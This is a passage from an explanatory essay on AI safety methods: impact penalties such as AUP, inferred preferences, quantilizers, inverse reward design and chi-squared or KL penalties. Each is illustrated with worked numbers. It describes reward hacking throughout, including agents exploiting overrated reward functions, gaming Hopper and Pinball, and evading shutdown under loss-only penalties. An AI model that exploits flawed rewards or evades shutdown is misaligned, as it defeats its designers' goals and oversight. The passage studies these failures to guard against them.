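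But measuring the penalty this way requires a lot of data. With β = 1, a penalty of 9 means the person does nothing about 8,100 times for each time they spill the paint. The designers would need to observe many thousands of choices in that state, and they would learn nothing about states that nobody visits. The robot would also need the same abilities as the person. If it differs from the person or works somewhere new, the designers need a reward function again, and the theorems apply.

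Skalse and Abate point out that assuming the wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward function, which makes no difference to a maximiser. But it does change the size of a penalty. If the true β is 1 and the designers assume 10, the penalty above will be a tenth of its correct size. Raising λ would not fully correct this if the designers learned the functions from people who make mistakes at different rates.

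Skalse and Abate suggest that designers who use inverse reinforcement learning should consider algorithms that allow for a wrong reward function, and they cite AUP as an example. AUP would offer less protection if its auxiliary functions came from the same faulty inferences.

### Preferences implicit in the surroundings

People's surroundings may be an easier source of partial information about their preferences. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer preferences from how people have already arranged their surroundings. If a fragile vase is still intact in a busy room, the people there have probably taken care not to break it.

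Their algorithm considers what a person, Alice, might have done before the robot arrived. It then looks for the reward function under which her behaviour would most probably have led to the current state of the room. The robot adds this function to the reward its designers specified and maximises the sum, so this is direct use. Shah and colleagues compared it with two impact penalties in small grid worlds:

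| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on differences from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pick apples without being told | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Put a battery in the train when told | Pass | Only if the penalty is weak | Only if the penalty is weak | Pass |
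| Put a battery in the train without being told | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The battery tests show the advantage of knowing something about values. Using a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. The algorithm inferred from one missing battery and the still-running train that Alice wanted the train to run.

The last test shows a disadvantage, because the robot broke a distant vase. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started and treated every location as equally likely, it avoided the vase, because from some of those locations she would have had to walk round it.

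Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm the wrong number of steps for how long Alice had been acting. When the number was too low, the robot learned less about her preferences and performed worse, but no worse than with the specified reward alone. When it was too high, the robot still learned what to avoid but was worse at inferring tasks. For example, if Alice had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it inferred that she didn't care much about apples. This is encouraging for impact penalties, which require information about what to avoid but not about which tasks to do.

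The algorithm's designers still have to give it a model of how the world works and a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. That list is already a simplified account of what might matter. The algorithm also misses things that people value but didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human activity. A value-agnostic penalty might protect the oxygen, because losing it would rule out many goals.

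This suggests combining the two approaches. In her reply about the bucket, Krakovna proposed using the starting state to infer which auxiliary functions deserve more weight. The penalty could still protect things that Alice never had a chance to damage, as long as no function's weight fell to zero. Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with impact penalties but did not test the two together.

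### What each aim requires

The table lists the possible aims of a penalty, with direct use in the last row for comparison.

| Aim | What designers must know about people's values | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent from gaining power | Possibly nothing | A catastrophe that brings the agent no power, such as an escaped virus |
| Prevent damage that almost everyone would object to | Which things matter, and very roughly how much | The designers leave something out |
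| Keep options open until people reveal the true utility function | Which complete utility functions are plausible, and how probable each one is | The true function had little or no probability |
| Prevent every unwanted side effect | What particular things mean to particular people | The robot spills the widow's bathwater |
| Maximise the utility function directly | Nearly everything, including the value of situations that nobody has seen | The agent seeks out a situation that the function greatly overrates |

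## What is given up by using a utility function indirectly?

An impact penalty can work with less information about human values than an agent needs to maximise them, but it doesn't give the agent anything to do. Suppose designers have learned that people want a clean floor and have a utility function that represents this. A robot that maximises the function will mop a dirty floor. An AUP robot with the same function in its auxiliary set has no reason to mop, and will incur a small penalty if it does, because mopping now leaves it better able to get the floor clean than waiting a step would. The designers still have to write a primary reward for every job they want done.

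Indirect use has other drawbacks. It penalises good changes along with bad ones, it is safe only if the penalty strength λ is in the right range, and it requires the agent to predict effects on many goals in a world it can only partly see. Some cautious forms of direct use avoid these drawbacks and still tolerate errors that would be disastrous for a plain maximiser.

### Good changes cost as much as bad ones

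Suppose a system monitors a river beside a town. Its only auxiliary function gives 1 point for each step that begins with the town dry, and the discount factor is 0.9. One day the river is about to flood the town permanently unless the system warns people immediately. On another day the river is calm, but the system could flood the town by opening a gate.

| Action | Value of doing nothing | Value of acting | Penalty | Penalty divided by the scale |
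|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn people about a flood | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Cause a flood | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve, so it penalises a warning that averts a flood as heavily as causing the flood. The default scale from 2019 makes the penalty for the warning ten times as large as the penalty for the flood, because it divides by the value of doing nothing, which is low just before a disaster. A penalty on losses alone would allow the warning, but it would also allow an agent to evade shutdown.

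The designers can reward warnings in the primary reward, but only if they think of them in advance. Schimpf and Fluri's *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* makes this objection to AUP, relative reachability and the future-task bonus. None of the three distinguishes good high-impact actions from bad ones, so they discourage both unless the designers explicitly reward the action in the primary reward. Its example is an aligned AI that has to stop someone from building a dangerous one, perhaps by melting all the world's GPUs. Designers might reasonably refuse to give any system that job, but it is harder to defend a system that fails to warn people about a flood.

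Lindner and colleagues give a milder example, in which an agent doing its ordinary work discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. People would want the agent to remove it, but an impact penalty would discourage the agent from doing so.

They also describe a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the mass of waste. Suppose each batch earns 1 point and the plant can use either of two reactions, one producing 1 kg of toxic waste and the other 3 kg of oxygen. The system earns 1 − λ from the toxic reaction and 1 − 3λ from the harmless one, so it chooses the toxic reaction when λ is between 0 and 1 and shuts the plant down when λ exceeds 1. Even very rough separate weights for the two kinds of waste would solve this, because the system would choose the harmless reaction as long as a kilogram of toxic waste counted more than three times as much as a kilogram of oxygen.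 But the designers would need to know which waste was toxic.

An agent could also ask people before it does anything with a large impact. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. A commenter on Schimpf and Fluri's post proposed something similar, and one of the two replied that almost every decision involves some conflict between outcomes, so people might end up making nearly all the decisions. People would also have to understand the agent's plan well enough to judge it. In the river example, asking the question would itself warn people, so the designers would have to exempt questions from the penalty.

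#### When doing nothing leads to disaster

Schimpf and Fluri suspect that an inaction baseline can also disable a safeguard. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task bonus counts a goal only if an imagined idle agent could also reach it. Suppose a second, hostile AI will destroy the world unless the first one stops it. If the first AI were idle, no goal would be reachable after the destruction, so the bonus is zero from then on, whatever the real AI does. Even if the real AI prevents the disaster, the bonus no longer restrains it as it maximises its primary reward. They present this as a hypothesis and ran no experiments.

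### Choosing λ

If λ is too low, an agent will accept the penalty for a harmful plan because the plan earns more primary reward, and if λ is too high, the agent will do nothing. The designers need a value between these limits, and errors in the auxiliary functions can narrow that range.

Suppose a system can develop a drug in two ways. The careful way earns 6 points of primary reward and changes the average attainable utility by 1. The quick way earns 10 points but pollutes a river, which changes the average by 4. Doing nothing earns 0. The system prefers the careful way to the quick one if λ is above (10 − 6) / (4 − 1), about 1.33, and prefers it to doing nothing if λ is below 6.

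Now suppose the auxiliary functions have a worst-case error of ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, each measured change can be wrong by up to 20ε, by the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the errors make the quick way look milder and the careful way look more drastic:

| Error ε | Measured impact, quick way | Measured impact, careful way | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
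| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 6.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.54 | 5.00 |
| 0.025 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.04 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.86 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

With λ at 3, the system chooses the careful way for every error up to 0.04. With λ at 1.4, which would be safe if the functions were correct, an error of 0.01 is enough to make it pollute the river. With an error of 0.05, no value of λ works. The designers can allow for some error by setting λ well above the lower limit, but they can't know the lower or upper limit, because both depend on the harmful plans that the system might find.

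#### Lowering λ until the agent acts

Designers often start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent does what they want. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can fail, because a step of fixed size may jump from a λ at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein, who noted earlier that the useful range of λ can be very small and hard to find safely.

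The drug example shows how an error in the auxiliary functions can cause such a jump. Suppose the designers start λ at 8 and halve it each time. If the functions are correct, the system does nothing at 8 and develops the drug carefully at 4. If the error is 0.04, the system still does nothing at 4 and pollutes the river at 2. Smaller steps would help with an error of 0.04 but not with one of 0.05, because the system then goes straight from doing nothing to carrying out the harmful plan when λ falls just below 3.33.

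Such a failure is acceptable in a simulation, as long as the range of safe λ values is the same in the real world. Overman and Bayati's method raises λ after each harmful action, so designers don't have to fix its value in advance, but some harm must happen before the method can adjust it. In the delayed specification game, the chance of correction determines λ, but designers can rely on that value only if they trust their prior.

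#### Limiting impact directly

A large enough primary reward outweighs the penalty at any useful λ, even if the auxiliary functions are perfect. If the quick way earned 100 points instead of 10, λ would have to be above 31 to prevent it, but the system stops doing the task the careful way once λ reaches 6.

Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can be seen as a stand-in for a limit on total impact. In the drug example, stating the limit directly works better. Suppose the designers forbid any plan with a measured impact above 2.5. The system then develops the drug carefully, however much reward the quick way would bring. It does so until ε reaches 0.075, whereas no λ works once ε exceeds about 0.044. A limit doesn't remove the error, and the designers still have to choose a number, but the system can't exceed the limit in exchange for more primary reward.

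#### Agents that predict too much

λ is harder to set in a chaotic environment, where small actions have large effects later. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A penalty that reacts strongly to atypical actions does little damage to the agent's usefulness. But if typical actions also have large measured effects, the agent either does nothing or has a λ too low to protect anyone.

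This gets worse as agents improve, because a better predictor foresees more consequences of every step. Designers could describe the world more coarsely so that the agent ignores details, but an advanced agent may change its own description of the world. Another proposal is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two exact courses of events. Disturbances that would have happened anyway then largely average out. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of this proposal.

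The planning version of AUP adds a different problem, because it assumes the agent does nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues note that a robot can jump under this assumption but can't plan its landing, so a safe manoeuvre of several steps may look like a fall.

### Agents that can't see everything

An agent can calculate its impact only if it knows roughly what state the world is in. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that this restricts impact measures to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because advanced agents work in open-ended surroundings that nobody can fully observe. He proposes that regulators instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. An agent always knows its own actions, so the rule needs neither a description of the world nor any utility functions. For example, if experience shows that sequences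 of 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators might allow 100. The rule assumes that developers have already excluded actions that are dangerous by themselves.

The objection applies less to AUP than to measures that count reachable states. Schimpf and Fluri think AUP should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, which it can do without seeing everything. The SafeLife experiments partly support this, because a penalty based on a summary of the agent's view reduced side effects in a game with billions of states.

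But a limited view can make the penalty wrong even if every auxiliary function is exact. Suppose slamming a door will break any vase behind it, and breaking a vase incurs a penalty of 9. A robot that thinks there is a 5% chance of a vase expects a penalty of 0.45. If it wrongly thinks the chance is 0.5%, it expects only 0.045. This mistake about the world shrinks the expected penalty, as an error in the utility function would.

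AUP can also penalise an agent for finding things out. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and an auxiliary function gives a point for every step that begins with the key in the robot's hand. Opening a drawer takes one step. If the robot first spends a step looking through the gaps, it will go straight to the right drawer. Under the auxiliary function, looking has an action value of 8.1, compared with 7.7 for doing nothing, so the robot is penalised by about 0.4 for learning where the key is.

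A direct maximiser needs to know about its surroundings only as far as they affect one function. An AUP agent has to predict effects on every function in its auxiliary set, and the penalty is unreliable until it has learned to do so. Schimpf and Fluri object that an agent learning this in the real world may do harm before the penalty works, while what it learns in a simulation may not carry over.

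### Maximising more cautiously

Designers who don't trust their utility function can still use it directly if they restrict how the agent pursues it. Three methods do this, and each tolerates a different kind of error.

#### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the designers first choose a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. A 0.1-quantilizer then ranks these actions by the approximate utility function and samples from the top 10%.

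A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of a base distribution of actions, ranked by utility. Any action is therefore at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and the expected damage is at most ten times as high. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 does 1,000 points of damage that the designers forgot to include in the utility function, so that ordinary behaviour does 0.1 points of damage on average. The expected damage is then at most 1 point for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 10 for a 0.01-quantilizer. A maximiser could choose the damaging plan every time and do 1,000 points of damage.

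The error in the function can be very large as long as ordinary behaviour rarely encounters it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that chooses at random among places with high observed rewards. Suppose a robot can settle in any of 10,000 places with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a faulty sensor gives one worthless place the highest score. A maximiser goes there and earns 0. A robot that chooses at random among the hundred places with scores of at least 0.99 earns at least 0.98 on average. According to the paper, the guarantee may be much weaker if the agent has to travel between good places instead of staying in one.

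Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how good the omitted effects can be. Suppose half of ordinary plans have an unlisted benefit of 1,000 points and the other half an unlisted harm of 1,000. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the stated function ranks the harmful half higher, even a 0.5-quantilizer loses 1,000 points every time. Carey proves that if omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If there is a limit on how bad they can be but not on how good, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain maximisation.

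Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forwards but earns its stated reward by leaning forwards. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finish line quickly but earns reward for being further to the right. In Video Pinball, the player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers don't want.

Maximisers exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers outperformed them. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. They did slightly worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee.

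Repeated choices are a further weakness. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions ten times in a row can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans instead keeps the factor at ten, but the designers then need a base distribution over whole plans.

A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits its usefulness. MIRI gives the example of a system asked to reduce cancer rates, which might do so by increasing some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is less likely to choose this plan if it is improbable under the base distribution. But if people's ordinary research plans have a one in a million chance of finding a cure, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance. An AUP agent has no such limit. If a plan's measured impact is low, the agent can carry it out even if no person would have thought of it.

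#### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, so it is informative about those situations but may be meaningless in others.

In their example, Alice designs a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered. Any score for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so the robot can't infer what score she would have wanted. It considers many reward functions that fit her choice and picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them.

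Suppose the target is worth 1 point and each step subtracts 0.05 points. The route through the lava takes four steps and the route around it takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 points.

| | Average over the candidates | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 0.8 | −9.2 |
| Round the lava | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A robot that maximises the average score goes through the lava, while the cautious robot goes round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging ignores the uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as a single utility function with the average scores.

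In small grid worlds, the method reduced how often the robot entered lava, even when the robot had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each square. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned to recognise only dirt, grass and target squares. The classifier's labels aren't a linear function of the raw measurements, so the method had to both find a linear reward function that matched the behaviour and work out how uncertain that function was.

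The paper gives no bound on performance, but a short derivation gives one. Suppose the robot scores each plan relative to staying where it is, so that staying put scores 0 under every candidate. If the true function is among the candidates and the robot checks them all, its chosen plan is at least as good as staying put under the true function. If the closest candidate has a worst-case error of ε, the plan can be worse than staying put by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The robots in the experiments checked only a sample of candidates, so they didn't have this guarantee.

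Choosing a reference point is like choosing a baseline for an impact penalty. If the reference point is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. In an initial comparison, the best reference point was the average behaviour that the stated reward produced in Alice's original environment.

Like AUP, the method gives up good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation to the true function.

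#### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues instead keep the agent's behaviour close to that of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when the approximate reward function correlates with the true one on the base policy's behaviour. The bound depends on the measure of closeness, and they recommend the chi-squared divergence, χ², which squares the proportional change in how often each situation occurs and averages the result over the base policy's behaviour.

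A short calculation shows how such a bound can arise. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The approximate reward then consists of r times the true reward plus an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of behaviour of size χ² can raise the average error by at most that standard deviation times √χ², so

True gain ≥ (approximate gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

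Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the approximate reward by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound allows the true reward to fall by as much as 0.25 standard deviations. Even large errors in the approximate function don't matter in situations the base policy never visits, because χ² is infinite for any policy that visits them. Carey's warning that a weighted sum of imitation and maximisation can lose without limit therefore doesn't apply to a penalty on χ².

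Developers of language models usually penalise a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the change in frequency, so it rises much less when rare events become common. In two invented cases that illustrate the difference, a reward model greatly overrates one worthless answer, and training makes that answer more frequent.

| | First case | Second case |
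|---|---|---|
| Original frequency of the answer | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| How much the reward model overrates it | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Frequency after training | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gain in approximate reward | 10 | 1,000 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| χ² divergence | 100 | 1,000,000 |

From the first case to the second, the false gain rises a hundredfold while the KL divergence falls. If errors can be arbitrarily large and don't become rare too quickly as they grow, a model can raise its approximate reward without limit with almost no KL penalty. This causes the bad outcomes that *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports for heavy-tailed errors. A penalty on χ² catches both cases, but the bound above also assumes the error has a finite standard deviation, which is false for the heaviest tails.

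Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that policies reach, as well as the actions they take. A driver who turns the wheel wrongly once takes almost the same actions as a good driver but may end up on the pavement. In their experiments, comparing situations led to a higher true reward than comparing actions in every environment. Penalties based on actions were hard to tune in some of them, because a penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking left little room for improvement. Designers who use this method have to choose a penalty strength too, though the results were less sensitive to that choice with χ² than with KL.

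### One learned function as both goal and penalty

Designers with a good learned function may want to use it both as the primary reward and in the auxiliary set. If it is the only auxiliary function, the penalty adds almost nothing.

Suppose a robot is in a place that gives 1 point per step and can move permanently to one that seems better. In the first case, the new place is better. In the second, it is worthless, but the learned function overrates it. The discount factor is 0.9, and the penalty is not scaled.

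| | Real improvement | False improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Points per step in the new place, as learned | 2 | 10 |
| Gain from moving, as learned | 9 | 81 |
| Penalty before multiplying by λ | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| λ needed to stop the robot | Above 10 | Above 10 |

No single value of λ both stops the false improvement and allows the real one. The penalty for the robot's best action equals what the robot would lose by waiting one step, so the penalty rises in proportion to the gain the robot expects. The λ needed to stop a one-move improvement is 1/(1 − γ), whatever the size of the error. If the improvement takes k moves and the robot earns nothing on the way, the λ needed is 1/(k(1 − γ)). The penalty therefore distinguishes plans by their length, but not by whether the improvement is real. With the default scale, the λ needed to stop the false improvement would be 829.

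Leaving out something like the clean floor also defeats both uses, because neither the goal nor the penalty then protects it.

The combination works better if the auxiliary set also contains functions with different errors. Suppose the designers add nine such functions, each giving a point per step for something the robot can do only near its present place. The robot can come back from the real improvement in one step, so each attainable utility falls only from 10 to 9.1. It can never leave the worthless place, so each one falls from 10 to 1 there. Averaged over all ten functions, the penalty is 0.9 for the real improvement and 8.9 for the false one.

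Even so, it takes a λ of at least 9.1 to stop the false improvement, because the robot expects to gain so much from it. But the designers can also cap the learned function at 2 points per step. The false improvement is then worth only 9 points and has a penalty of 8.2, so any λ above 1.1 stops it, while the real improvement remains worthwhile up to a λ of 10. With the cap, the learned function gives both places the same score, and the robot avoids the worthless one because it could never leave it.

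This protection works only if the false improvement is hard to undo. If the robot could leave the worthless place as easily as the good one, both would carry the same penalty. The robot would go to the worthless place and earn nothing, but its designers could still correct the function and send it somewhere else.

The table compares the ways of using an approximate utility function.

| Use | What the designers need | Typical failure | Usefulness |
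|---|---|---|---|
| Plain direct use | A function that is accurate wherever the agent can go | The agent seeks out a situation that the function overrates | Highest, if the function is right |
| Cautious direct use | A trusted policy, or a set of candidates that includes the true function | The trusted behaviour hides large harms, or the true function is missing | Good in familiar situations, but the agent misses unusual opportunities |
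| Indirect use | A separate primary reward, auxiliary functions that register the harm, a safe baseline and a suitable λ | The penalty misses a harm, or the agent does nothing | Limited to low-impact ways of doing the stated task |
| One function as both goal and penalty | The same as for plain direct use | One error defeats both | About the same as plain direct use, or none if λ is high |
| A capped learned goal with other functions in the penalty | A roughly correct goal, and auxiliary functions with different errors | A false improvement is easy to reverse, or every function misses the same harm | Higher than indirect use alone, because the agent pursues what people want |
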